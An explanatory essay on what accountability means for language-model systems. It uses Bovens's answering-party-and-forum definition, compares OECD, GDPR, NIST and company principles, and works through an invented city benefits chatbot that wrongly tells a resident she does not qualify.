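# Accountability in language-model systems: what the word can mean, how to specify it and how to measure it

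## What accountability is, and who takes part in a language-model system

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England had landowners declare their holdings, and royal officials entered the declarations in the Domesday Books. Those landowners had to account to the king, whereas people who speak of accountability today mostly mean that ministers, agencies and companies should account to the public.

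Language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, have brought the term "accountability" into software design because institutions now use them to communicate with the people they serve. On 29 September 2026 the US government opened America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources, with Google as technology partner, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The doctor Céline Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported both right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026). A person who acts on a wrong answer may reasonably want to know who is accountable for it.

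### Bovens's definition

Much of the work on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Critics of the European Union were complaining of "accountability deficits", and Bovens wanted a way to establish whether an official or an agency was subject to accountability at all. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) sets out seven conditions: (1) there is an answering party (Bovens writes "actor") and a forum, the person or body to which it owes the account; (2) the answering party has a duty (3) to explain and justify (4) its own conduct; the forum can (5) ask questions and (6) pass judgement; and (7) the answering party may face consequences. The answering party can be one official or a whole organisation, and the forum can be a manager, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. A complete claim about a particular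 system has to name more than this, including the standard, which is the rule or expectation by which the forum judges.

Accountability has three stages. The answering party tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, why. The forum then questions the account and finally judges it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta (1215). Clause 61 created a forum of twenty-five barons. Any four of them could bring an offence before the king and claim redress, and if he gave none, the barons could use force.

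Scholars disagree about the last condition. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The possibility is enough, so a forum that hears a good account and imposes nothing has still held someone to account. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries investigate complaints and can win redress without any power to punish. Bad publicity and vetoes also count as consequences. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, and parliament may then put pressure on the minister.

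Kun is blunter: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Jonathan Fox, as summarised in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), instead treats accountability as a matter of degree. An institution that has to answer questions shows a soft form of accountability, and a harder form if somebody can also punish it or make it compensate. For anyone judging a real system, choosing between these positions matters less than noticing when nobody can impose these consequences.

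O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) raise a different objection, that the forum model is too narrow. They add other spaces in which people hold each other to account, including a "bazaar" that grows out of ground-level exchange. Their objection fits ordinary life, where people often account for themselves without any recognisable tribunal. The advantage of the narrow definition is that an outsider can check whether each of its conditions is met.

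### A virtue and a mechanism

People also use the word as praise. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes this use, which treats accountability as a virtue, from the relation just described. People and organisations have this virtue when they are open, fair, and ready to respond and to own up. Politicians like the word for that reason. Bovens cites a survey by the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, who found it in the titles of between 50 and 70 bills before the US Congress in each two-year term from 2001 to 2006. Most of those bills hardly used the word again and did not define it.

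Accountability as a mechanism is an arrangement in which one party must answer to another, whatever the first party's character. A conscientious official whom nobody can question is therefore not accountable in this sense.

Accountability fails as a virtue when someone behaves badly, and as a mechanism when the forum does not exist or does not work. Even a mechanism that meets every condition may achieve little. Bovens describes research by Thomas Schillemans on the supervisory boards of independent public agencies. The directors gave their boards ample information, answered their questions and felt unable to ignore their judgement, so the accountability relation was real. But the boards often "went native" and provided few checks on the agencies.

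Bovens keeps both senses of accountability, as good conduct and as answering to a forum. A forum needs some idea of good conduct to judge by, and ideals mean little if no forum enforces them. He applies the distinction to a debate about civil servants from around 1940. Herman Finer wanted arrangements for correcting and punishing officials, while Carl Friedrich relied on their own sense of responsibility. Bovens thinks part of their disagreement came from using one word for two things.

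### Five words that are not synonyms

Writers on AI often confuse accountability with responsibility, liability, transparency, explainability or auditability. Each of these can exist without accountability. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trace several gaps in the field to this kind of confusion.

Responsibility can mean a task that someone has to do, or having helped cause what happened. A person can be responsible in the causal sense without being accountable, as in an example of Dubnick's that Cranefield and Oren repeat. A bus passenger leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and they meet because of it and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will ever demand an account of it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that,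 conversely, an organisation may hold someone accountable for a process whose design that person cannot alter.

Liability is narrower than accountability. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of AI principles, ties liability to the adverse legal implications of what a person or organisation did or failed to do. Suppose a hosting company's contract obliges it to refund a fixed sum for every hour its service is down. If the company pays after an outage, it has met its liability without explaining anything to anyone.

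In October 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record for the government's own chatbot. The record, *GOV.UK Chat*, gives the exact version of the model, the supplier, the post of the official who owns the service, and the twelve months for which the team stores questions and answers. Under "Appeals and review", DSIT writes in two sentences that the tool makes no decisions and only summarises guidance. The department gives an email address but sets out no way for someone the chatbot misinformed to obtain a judgement or a correction. Publishing the record did not create such a way, though the person may have other ways, for instance through a member of parliament.

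Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced a given output. A bank could show a rejected applicant which entries on her form counted against her, and by how much, without giving her anyone to dispute the rule with. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this "description without judgement".

Auditability means that a third party could check a system using the records its operators have kept. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, teaches it as one of two components of accountability, along with answerability. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, a company may store complete, tamper-proof logs of every answer in an archive that no auditor has a right to open.

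### How a language-model system fits together

A language model is only one part of a chatbot. It is a large mathematical function that a company has fitted to a vast body of text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This probability is written P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are all the tokens before it. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete.

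Builders add other components around the model. They write instructions, which accompany every question and set the chatbot's task, tone and limits. They add document search, which finds relevant passages and puts them in the model's input so that the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. They may connect tools, which are external functions the model can call, such as a calculator or a customer database. People use the system through an interface, usually a web page or an app.

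A question to GOV.UK Chat passes through most of these components. The user types it into the GOV.UK app. Software rejects the question if it detects a pattern such as an email address or card number. The model then classifies the remaining questions by type, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that official guidance can answer. For a question of the last type, the search component compares its meaning with roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 government pages and sends the closest matches to the model, with instructions to answer only from them. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user receives the answer with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them. The Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, concedes in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that no application of this kind is completely foolproof.

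A system's mistakes can do more harm when it can use tools. America.gov opened as an information service only, but Oberoi reports plans for forms, applications and renewals from 2027. A mistake could then end up in a filed application as well as in a reply.

The same question can get different answers. Builders often have the software draw the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose that at the decisive point the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a token that leads to "you qualify" and 0.3 to one that leads to "you do not". About three in ten people who ask will then be told that they do not qualify. Builders can remove most of this variation by making the software take the most probable token every time, but a slightly different wording or an earlier turn in the conversation can still shift the probabilities or lead the system to retrieve different documents.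 Consistent answers can also be wrong, and Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that comparing repeated answers cannot expose an error that the model makes confidently every time.

The system also changes after release. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service described GOV.UK Chat as a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. By 2026 it ran on Anthropic's models and largely rewritten software, and the pages it searches change daily. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the America.gov chatbot's behaviour changed within days of its launch. It first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, which led to speculation that the administration had interfered. New instructions, a new filter or a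 new model could each have that effect, and a user cannot tell which one did. A regulator may therefore inspect a version of the system that the public is no longer using a week later.

### The parties

The model developer, which for GOV.UK Chat is Anthropic, trains and releases the model. The application builder turns the model into a product by adding instructions, document search, tools and an interface, and the deployer uses the product in its own work. The Government Digital Service is both builder and deployer of GOV.UK Chat, but an institution that buys a chatbot usually deploys a product that another organisation built.

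A builder controls much of a system but still depends on others. According to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), the team behind another British government chatbot chooses the web pages it may use, its topics, its instructions and its model. The team picked GPT-5 at release from a menu that included models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the chatbot's search relies on Microsoft Bing's index of the web.

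An affected person is someone whose interests an output affects, whether or not they use the system. For example, when a caseworker asks the system about a claim, the output may affect the claimant. A regulator is a public authority with the power to inspect and penalise the other parties. Chaturvedi and colleagues count affected people and regulators among the forums to which the other parties answer. They add that no single party has a complete view of how the system behaves.

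The chatbot itself is not an answering party. *Follow the Norm* (2026) observes that AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their human-like manner encourages users to treat them as accountable. A chatbot will produce reasons and an apology on request, but a fine or a dismissal would not punish it. If its developers alter it in response to a judgement, they are the ones who have answered. Cranefield and Oren study how software agents might give accounts to one another and accept correction. But even in their imagined example of a fleet of earthquake-relief robots, a human operator questions the machines, and a supervisor later finds that the operator cut back maintenance without consulting a technician.

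### The benefits chatbot

Suppose a city office answers residents' questions about benefits with a chatbot. A contractor built the chatbot on a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers and which the contractor accesses over the internet. The chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month. One resident asks whether she can claim a certain payment, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not qualify. She takes the answer as the city's word, does not apply, and misses the deadline.

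The fault could lie almost anywhere. The document search may have returned rules that no longer apply, or it may have found the right page and the model missed an exception in it. The contractor's instructions may have favoured short, definite replies, or the city's own guidance may have been unclear. The refusal may even have resulted from chance in how the model samples tokens, in which case the same question a minute later would have received the correct answer.

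When she complains, the city office could point to a notice that answers may contain errors, the contractor could confirm that it keeps logs, and the model developer could refer her to its published documentation. Someone at the counter might apologise sincerely. She would still have missed the deadline, and nobody would yet have had to justify the answer to anyone with the power to judge it. What would have to be in place before she asked her question for someone to answer for what the chatbot told her?

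## How to tell which meaning of accountability a document uses

Suppose the city office had promised "accountable AI" before it opened its benefits chatbot. A lawyer might take this to mean the resident could sue over a wrong answer. An engineer might expect the system to keep logs, and a data-protection officer might expect the city to hold proof that it followed the rules. The city could meet both of these expectations without owing the resident any explanation. Readers of such a promise therefore have to work out what its writer meant.

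### Seven meanings

The OECD comes close to Bovens's sense, in which people answer for their conduct. Its principle 1.5 says that those who develop, deploy or operate AI should be "accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems", each according to their role. But after a failure, Bovens wants a forum that can judge it, whereas the OECD writes of "taking action to ensure a better outcome in the future". A city that fixed its chatbot for future residents would have taken such action, even if it did nothing for the resident the chatbot had already failed.

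In European data-protection law, accountability means being able to prove compliance. Article 5(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to "be able to demonstrate compliance with" the principles in Article 5(1), which include lawful processing, accuracy and security. The controller therefore has to gather evidence before anyone asks for it. These principles concern personal data, so the city office could prove that it had processed the resident's question lawfully and stored it securely even though its advice about the payment was wrong.

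Engineers often use the word to mean traceability, the ability to reconstruct an output afterwards from records. The OECD also asks for this in the same principle, so that people can analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which describes a November 2024 meeting of 78 people from research, government and industry, uses Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll's distinction between technical and legal accountability. Software has technical accountability if it produces evidence of what it did and why, in a record that reveals any tampering. Legal accountability begins when courts and political bodies use that evidence to hold people responsible, "meting out punishments when warranted".

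Legal accountability in this sense overlaps with liability. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, according to Chaturvedi and colleagues. Lower fines, of up to €7.5 million or 1%, apply to organisations that give the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, regardless of the conduct they are accounting for. Neither fine would go to the resident, who would need a separate claim to get compensation.

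Other writers treat explaining outputs as part of accountability. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, call a system accountable if "its functionality and decisions can be explained" to users, governing bodies and others. They add that these people should be able to appeal and that a means of remedy should exist, so an explanation alone would meet only part of their definition.

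The same review also treats accountability as a trait of the AI. Baker and Xiang begin their definition with a model that "can justify its decisions", and they report that academic writers want AI systems to be accountable so that the systems can be liable. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, objects that responsibility for harm belongs to the developers and organisations that design, deploy and operate the system. One can accept his objection and still want a model that gives honest reasons, but that trait doesn't settle who must answer when the reasons are bad.

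Albiston and colleagues note that people may take a language model's accountability to mean that its behaviour matches human values or obeys the law. Developers then often test for it with a benchmark, a standard set of questions about morality, ethics or law. To pass, the model has to answer hundreds of them correctly. Albiston and colleagues object that benchmarks are incomplete and carry social and cultural bias. Even a complete and unbiased benchmark would measure only how the model does across many questions, and would not give anyone a duty to explain the answer that one resident received.

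The table applies the seven meanings to the invented benefits chatbot.

| Meaning | What one would measure | What a good result would do for the resident |
|---|---|---|
| People answer for the system | Whether a named office must explain a wrong answer to a body that can judge it | Give her a judgement, and a new decision if the body has that power |
| Proof of compliance | The share of a rule's requirements for which the city holds evidence | Help only if the rule covers wrong advice |
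| Traceability | The share of answers that someone can reconstruct from the logs | Show what went wrong |
| Explanation of outputs | How often residents understand the reasons for an answer, and whether those reasons are the real ones | Perhaps let her notice the mistake in time |
| Legal liability | Whether a person who relied on a wrong answer can win damages, or a regulator can fine the city | Compensate her, if the claim is hers to bring |
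| A trait of the AI | How often the chatbot gives honest reasons and follows its rules | Make an error less likely, but give her nobody to complain to |
| A pass mark | The chatbot's score on a set of test questions | Make an error less likely, but give her nobody to complain to |

A single text can contain several of these meanings. Under the OECD's principle 1.5, people should answer for AI systems, ensure traceability and manage risks. The explanatory note adds that they should demonstrate proper functioning, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits. An organisation could meet only the parts about records and risk and still describe itself as following the principle.

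### What official bodies and companies write

Baker and Xiang compared 18 sets of principles for responsible AI. By their count, accountability appears in all four academic frameworks, all eight government texts and five of the six company texts. But their descriptions of the company texts show that the companies had agreed on little.

Microsoft wrote that people should be accountable for AI systems, which specifies an answering party but no forum. Google wrote that AI should "be accountable to people", which specifies a forum and, read literally, makes the AI the answering party. Google also promised explanations and opportunities for feedback and appeal. Meta described internal governance and appeals for users. Amazon wrote about governance without clear guidance on how to carry it out. IBM discussed accountability at length but left it out of its five main principles, and Samsung did not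 include it. A count that finds accountability at five of the six companies therefore has to include Amazon's governance and IBM's discussion.

Companies also rewrite their principles, so anyone who relies on one should keep a dated copy. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found that Google described its approach under three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google still promised human oversight and ways to give feedback, but accountability was no longer in a heading.

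Baker and Xiang report that government texts from the United States, China, India, Japan and Australia hold people accountable for AI, that those from the EU and the UK hold the AI itself accountable, and that Saudi Arabia's does both. They misread the EU text, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group set up by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines call for mechanisms, including auditing and redress, to ensure responsibility and accountability *for* AI systems and their outcomes, which means that somebody has to answer for the system. For the UK, Baker and Xiang cite the *National AI Strategy* of 2021 but quote no passage that makes the AI answerable, so their claim about it is weakly supported. Phrases such as "accountable AI" make this confusion more likely because they apply the adjective to the machine.

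Standards bodies mostly write about how an organisation should run itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups suggested outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Baker and Xiang note that a draft of the framework treated transparency and accountability as a single principle, as did the British and Japanese texts. This pairing makes it easy to mistake publishing information for answering to someone. NIST does not punish anyone for ignoring the framework, but Chaturvedi and colleagues report that it has acquired practical force through federal purchasing guidance, sector regulators and references in state laws.

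ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, differs in that outside bodies can certify an organisation against it. It sets requirements for a management system, with controls on policy, roles, impact assessment, data and relations with suppliers. The certifying body is a kind of forum, since it can ask questions and refuse a certificate. But it judges the organisation's arrangements, and Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that such arrangements can exist without having any effect. For example, a committee may meet regularly and never change a decision to deploy a system. If the city office held a certificate, the resident could infer that the office had procedures, but not that anyone had to reconsider her case.

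### How loosely researchers and developers use the word

Researchers have not settled on one meaning either. For their 2026 review, Chaturvedi and colleagues searched five databases for work published in English since January 2022. They found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies after removing duplicates and screening the rest. They then recorded which of five parts of accountability each study treats in substance: disclosing and justifying decisions, human oversight, organisational roles, moral and professional duty, or enforcement and redress. Studies treat oversight and disclosure most often. They least often treat enforcement and redress, which would matter most to a resident who has already missed her deadline. The reviewers give no figures for this ranking, so the size of the gap is unknown.

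The reviewers found that Bovens's definition predominates, but they did not record how many studies define accountability at all. The 122 studies need not be about accountability in particular, because the search accepted "oversight", "audit", "governance" or "risk management" in place of the word, and a study could qualify by addressing one related dimension. The search also required a term for a field of use, such as healthcare or finance, which excluded general work on the concept.

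Even this review contains two definitions. One defines accountability as the "structured capacity of a sociotechnical system" (the technology together with the people and organisations around it) to identify who is responsible, make them justify their choices, preserve traceability and enable redress. The other defines it as a relation between an answering party and a forum, as Bovens does. The city office might have much of the capacity without the relation if it could trace every answer to the employee responsible, but no forum ever asked that employee anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that researchers agree more on what accountability is than on how to measure it, and they propose some indicators of their own.

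Bartsch, Nguyen and colleagues took a statistical approach in *The Present and Future of Accountability for AI Systems* (2025). They collected 684 publications from information systems, a field that studies how people and organisations use computing, and 5,125 from other fields. They then used a program to represent each word in the abstracts as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. In information systems, the words closest to "accountability" concerned the potential of AI and the protection of people, while in other fields they concerned regulation, risk and properties of systems such as fairness. Bartsch and colleagues conclude that information-systems researchers treat accountability as a virtue and other researchers treat it as a mechanism.

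The data do not fully support this conclusion. The words about potential include terms for performance and accuracy, which have little to do with being ready to answer for one's conduct. The search was also very wide, accepting any publication that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "responsive" or "liab". A map of the terms that occur together in the larger group contains "responsiveness" alongside "tumor", "gene" and "breast cancer", so some of these papers are probably about how patients respond to treatment. Bartsch and colleagues read a random sample of 300 publications and judged them relevant. Even so, the study is better evidence that the word's associations differ between fields than that each field has a settled definition.

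Developers seldom use the word "accountability" in their technical reports. Aaronson and Moreno counted 24 terms connected with responsible AI in reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. They found 391 mentions in about 97,900 words, or 0.4%. Safety had 184 mentions and accountability had seven, all in OpenAI's report. Even seven may be too high, because the count included "account" and "accounted", so a phrase like "take into account" would have been counted.

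Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that companies do not write technical reports to explain their responsibilities, so a low count is weak evidence of how the companies behave. Their reading of company websites is more informative. None of the four companies they examined (these three and xAI) stated who among its staff, managers or directors was accountable for responsible AI. But Aaronson and Moreno use the word differently in their conclusion, where they write that DeepSeek shows a commitment to accountability by publishing enough technical detail for others to replicate its model. Replication lets outsiders check a result but does not show them who at the company would answer for a harmful one.

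### Why definitions stay rough

The meaning varies partly because each discipline brought its own. In politics, Bartsch and colleagues explain, accountability is a way to keep officials acting in the public's interest. In medicine it protects professionals' freedom to use their own judgement, provided that they use it for their patients. Journalists include the self-regulation of the press. Before the 2024 workshop, its organisers surveyed researchers with grants from a US programme on accountable software, who reported that their disciplines often used the same words for different things. Researchers also borrow heavily from other disciplines. Only 9% of the references in the information-systems papers that Bartsch and colleagues studied were to their own field, so a definition can easily be applied to a problem very different from the one it was meant for.

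The parties to a system also want different things from one another. Albiston and colleagues report that where one company builds on another's product, accountability can include expectations about disclosures, handovers, update schedules and how quickly a supplier responds to errors. They add that for companies, accountability can have more to do with protecting a reputation than with liability. The contractor behind the benefits chatbot could reasonably call the model developer accountable if it announced every update in advance, but the resident has no contract with either of them and no use for an update schedule.

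Vague promises are also convenient for companies, because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise of accountability that doesn't say to whom it is accountable. Sifakis observes that terms such as "responsible AI" feature prominently in technology companies' marketing. Albiston and colleagues describe how this vagueness can change what "accountability" means. An organisation adopts visible signs of compliance, such as a policy or an audit report, that do not match what its engineers do. Other organisations copy these signs to look legitimate. In time people treat the signs as accountability, so the regulated organisations have in effect defined their own duty. The workshop participants based this account on earlier research into how companies respond to law, and did not measure how common the process is among AI developers.

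But there is a good argument for leaving the word's meaning open. The OECD notes that accountability, responsibility and liability mean different things in different cultures and languages. It ties accountability to people's roles and to "applicable regulatory frameworks", which leaves each country to supply the details from its own law. A country where people usually take complaints to an ombudsman and one where they usually sue can therefore both accept the principle, which they could not do if it made a court the forum or fixed a penalty. The same argument applies to sectors. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a common template leaves out much of what each sector needs, and a hospital and a lender owe different explanations to different people.

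This openness stops helping once someone has to build, buy or judge a system. If the city's contract requires an "accountable" chatbot, the contractor may deliver logs while the city expects the contractor to explain errors and pay for them. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, argue that such concepts must become "detailed and enforceable requirements" to have any effect. They find the need to give an account at the core of every definition they consider. This suggests that a country or a company can choose its own forum and penalty, but a definition under which nobody has to give an account does not describe accountability.

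Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's voluntary AI principles. Accountability came up in 13 of the interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety and 18 for transparency and explainability. One interviewee pointed out that finding out who is accountable for a failure may require sensitive information that the parties want to keep private. A principle doesn't help developers resolve that conflict if it doesn't specify who may demand information.

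### A short reading test

A reader can tell which meaning a statement uses by asking who answers, to whom, and with what consequence. If only a model could be the one answering, the writer means a trait, an explanation or a test score. If an organisation must hold evidence and the text mentions no one who can demand it, the writer means traceability or readiness to prove compliance. If someone must pay but need not explain, the writer means liability. Only a text that specifies all three elements describes the full accountability relation. Sifakis would also ask which decisions the statement covers.

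In the OECD's principle 1.5, the parties who answer for AI are the organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate it. The text refers to their roles but does not say who does what, so the city, the contractor and the model developer could each blame another. The OECD wants records that allow "responses to inquiry", which implies that somebody may inquire, but it does not specify a forum. The only consequence it mentions is action towards a better outcome in future. The principle therefore uses "accountability" to mean that people answer for a system, and leaves national law to supply the forum and any penalty.

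The Australian government's principle, as Sanderson and colleagues summarise it, makes those responsible for each phase of a system's life "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes of the system". It is stricter than the OECD's on one point, since a person with a complaint should be able to find out who was responsible. It specifies no forum and no consequence. Under a separate principle on contestability, people should have "a timely process" to challenge a system that significantly affects them. Together, the two principles would give the resident someone to identify and a way to dispute the chatbot's answer. They would not specify who decides the dispute, or whether that person could accept her application late.

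## How to state an accountability claim completely

"The city office is accountable for its chatbot" is an incomplete claim because it names an answering party but no forum to answer to, standard or consequence. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) offers a way to complete such claims. It starts from Bovens's relation between an answering party and a forum, and sets out three conditions that make the relation possible, seven features that describe it and four goals it can serve.

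### Three conditions

Accountability usually follows delegation. One party, which Novelli and colleagues call the principal, gives another a task or a power, and the second party must then justify what it did with it. The principal is often also the forum, as when an employer questions an employee. The two can also be different parties, as when voters elect a mayor whom a court later judges. Novelli and colleagues treat them as one party for simplicity, although they note that the principal typically sets the rules and the forum only applies them.

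Their first condition is authority recognition by both parties. The principal accepts that the other party may act for it, and that party accepts that the forum will hold it to account. Without this recognition, reporting is voluntary. If the contractor sends the city error statistics only when it chooses to, the city has information but no accountability. Both sides must also accept the standards and procedures as legitimate.

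The next condition, interrogation, means that others can question the answering party. This separates accountability from moral responsibility, which people can assess privately by examining their own conduct. Novelli and colleagues conclude that someone accountable only to themselves is not accountable.

The last condition is limitation of power. The forum must be able to monitor how the other party uses its delegated power and evaluate the results, so that the party cannot use the power as it pleases. Novelli and colleagues do not list sanctions among their conditions, which makes their account less strict than those of Bovens or Kun.

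For the benefits chatbot, authority recognition is the condition most likely to fail. A tribunal that hears appeals against benefit decisions may have no power over a chatbot's answer if the city says the answer was only information. The resident would then have no forum, even if the logs were good.

### Seven features

The first feature is context (what for?), the setting in which the relation holds. It comes first because nobody can identify the parties without it. For AI, Novelli and colleagues describe context by field, function and degree of autonomy, as in "machine vision applied to medical diagnosis for decision support". Range (about what?) covers the tasks under scrutiny, which may belong to design, development or deployment. For example, choosing a bad data source is a design matter, and neglecting an update is a deployment matter.

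The answering party (who?) can be an individual, a company, a group whose members all account in the same way, or a hierarchy whose members account according to rank. The forum (to whom?) can be any of these too. Standards (according to what?) may be legal, ethical or technical, and privacy can be all three at once. The process (how?) can be internal, like a self-assessment, or external, like an audit or judicial review. It can also run partly through the system's own interface, where a person supervises the system in use. Implications (what follows?) range from a recommendation or a loss of reputation to fines, reparations and suspension.

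Novelli and colleagues illustrate the features with a loan. In lending (context), a bank that uses an AI answers to a customer for the algorithm that rates creditworthiness (range). The customer asks for an explanation (process) and may obtain a revised decision (implications). Novelli and colleagues answer "according to what?" with "discriminatory data", which describes what the bank did wrong. The standard would be the rule against discrimination that the bank broke by using the data. This mistake is easy to make, and it weakens a claim. The bank could reply that its data accurately reflect past lending, so the customer needs a rule under which accuracy is no defence.

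### Four goals

A claim can have all seven features without stating what the accountability is for. Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals. Compliance binds the answering party to ethical, legal or technical norms. Report ensures that the party records its conduct so that it can explain and justify what it did. Oversight means examining evidence and evaluating conduct, before or after the event. Enforcement determines what consequences the party must bear.

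Lawmakers often pursue several goals at once but stress one, and the goal they stress affects what they have to write. For compliance, they mainly need to specify the duties of designers and developers. For reporting, they need rules on what information is exchanged, and for oversight, they need to decide what powers the overseer has. For enforcement, they need to address how serious a breach is and how liability is divided.

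The choice also depends on timing. Proactive accountability sets requirements before anything goes wrong and relies on compliance and preliminary checks. Reactive accountability begins after an event, when the forum wants an explanation and somebody may face consequences. Novelli and colleagues found that the draft of the EU's AI Act combined the two but favoured the proactive kind, and placed most of the burden on the providers of high-risk systems. They expected reactive versions to become more common in the EU as general principles turned into specific law.

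Compliance is the goal most easily separated from accountability, and Novelli and colleagues connect it with Bovens's idea of accountability as a virtue. A claim about compliance therefore needs to name a forum, just as a claim about enforcement does.

### Two claims about one chatbot

The table states two claims about the benefits chatbot in full, with all details invented. In the contract claim, the contractor answers to the city, and the goal is compliance. In the tribunal claim, the city answers to the resident who missed her deadline, and the goal is enforcement.

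| Feature | Contract claim (compliance) | Tribunal claim (enforcement) |
|---|---|---|
| Context: what for? | Supplying a chatbot to a public body | Advising residents about their benefits |
| Range: about what? | Building, testing and updating the chatbot | The answer that she did not qualify, and the city's decision to let a chatbot give such answers |
| Answering party: who? | The contractor, represented by its project manager | The city office, represented by its head of benefits |
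| Forum: to whom? | The city's contract manager | A tribunal, on the resident's application |
| Standard: according to what? | The accuracy level and update times in the contract, checked against the city's guidance | The benefit rules in force on the day she asked, and the city's duty to advise correctly |
| Process: how? | A test before launch and a monthly check of sampled answers | A hearing at which she and the tribunal can question the city and see the records |
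| Implications: what follows? | A deadline for repairs, a lower payment or the end of the contract | Leave to apply late, payment of the missed benefit or compensation |

The chatbot could meet the contract claim but fail the tribunal claim. If the contract allowed one wrong answer in a hundred, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a month could give 100 wrong ones, including the one the resident received, and still comply. She would then have a good case against the city, but the city would have no case against the contractor.

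Her claim also shows the limits of treating the principal and the forum as one party. The tribunal delegated nothing to the city, and the resident, whose interests the service exists to protect, cannot judge the case. Novelli and colleagues define the forum broadly enough to include either, so anyone filling in this feature should specify both who judges and who may bring the case.

People can disagree about whether something is accountable because they have different forums in mind. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found to be remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders point to the governments, and its critics point to the people. The same disagreement would arise if a city praised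 its strict contract while residents complained that nobody would hear them.

The two claims lead to different designs, starting with the logs. For the contract claim, the contractor needs a sample of answers with a verdict on each, and a record of versions and updates. It can delete anything that identifies residents, because the city is judging a rate. For the tribunal claim, someone has to find one answer among 10,000, so each answer needs a reference number that the resident also receives. The log has to store that number with the exact wording, the time, the documents retrieved and the versions of the model and instructions in use. The city has to keep all this at least until the time limit for bringing a case has passed.

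The access required also differs. The contract manager can work from summaries, and the contractor may prefer to keep its instructions secret. The resident and the tribunal need to see the record of the resident's exchange, so the city must secure a right to obtain it from the contractor before any dispute arises. Kun points out that disclosure for accountability can conflict with privacy, safety and intellectual property. As a compromise, the resident could see her conversation while only the tribunal reads the contractor's instructions.

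After an error, the contractor repairs the chatbot, tests it again and adds the mistake to the monthly count, but none of this helps the resident. To help her, the city needs a way to reopen a missed deadline. It should also look for other people who received the same wrong answer. These arrangements cost more, and storing every benefits conversation creates a privacy risk because people's questions reveal their illnesses and debts. The city could instead let residents save a transcript, which would prove what the chatbot told them but wouldn't show why it gave that answer.

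Novelli and colleagues do not list time limits or the burden of proof as separate features. Both belong under process, and either could decide the case. If the resident has to prove what the chatbot told her and only the contractor holds the log, she may lose even if her claim is valid.

Adding more claims is not always better, either. Novelli and colleagues describe a problem of "many eyes", in which a growing number of forums each judge by their own criteria. The contract manager might reward short, definite answers while the tribunal expects every exception to appear. The contractor cannot satisfy both, and discovering this is less disruptive before the claims are put into practice.

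### Can accountability show which standard is right?

Somebody had to choose the standards in the table. Lechterman argues that they cannot be derived from accountability itself, because holding people to account means comparing their conduct with a standard that has already been chosen. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are accountable in many respects, and checking their obedience more strictly would not improve the orders. Software engineers can likewise be fully accountable to superiors who want profit at any social cost.

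The argument matters for AI because people disagree about the standards, such as whether an AI may reproduce existing inequalities so long as it does not deepen them, or must counteract them. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm with well-meaning designers that widens access to credit and reduces defaults, but treats certain people unfairly. The verdict depends on how much weight one gives to intentions, actions and results. Competing lists of principles add to the problem, because a company can pick the one that burdens it least. One count found 84 such initiatives in 2019.

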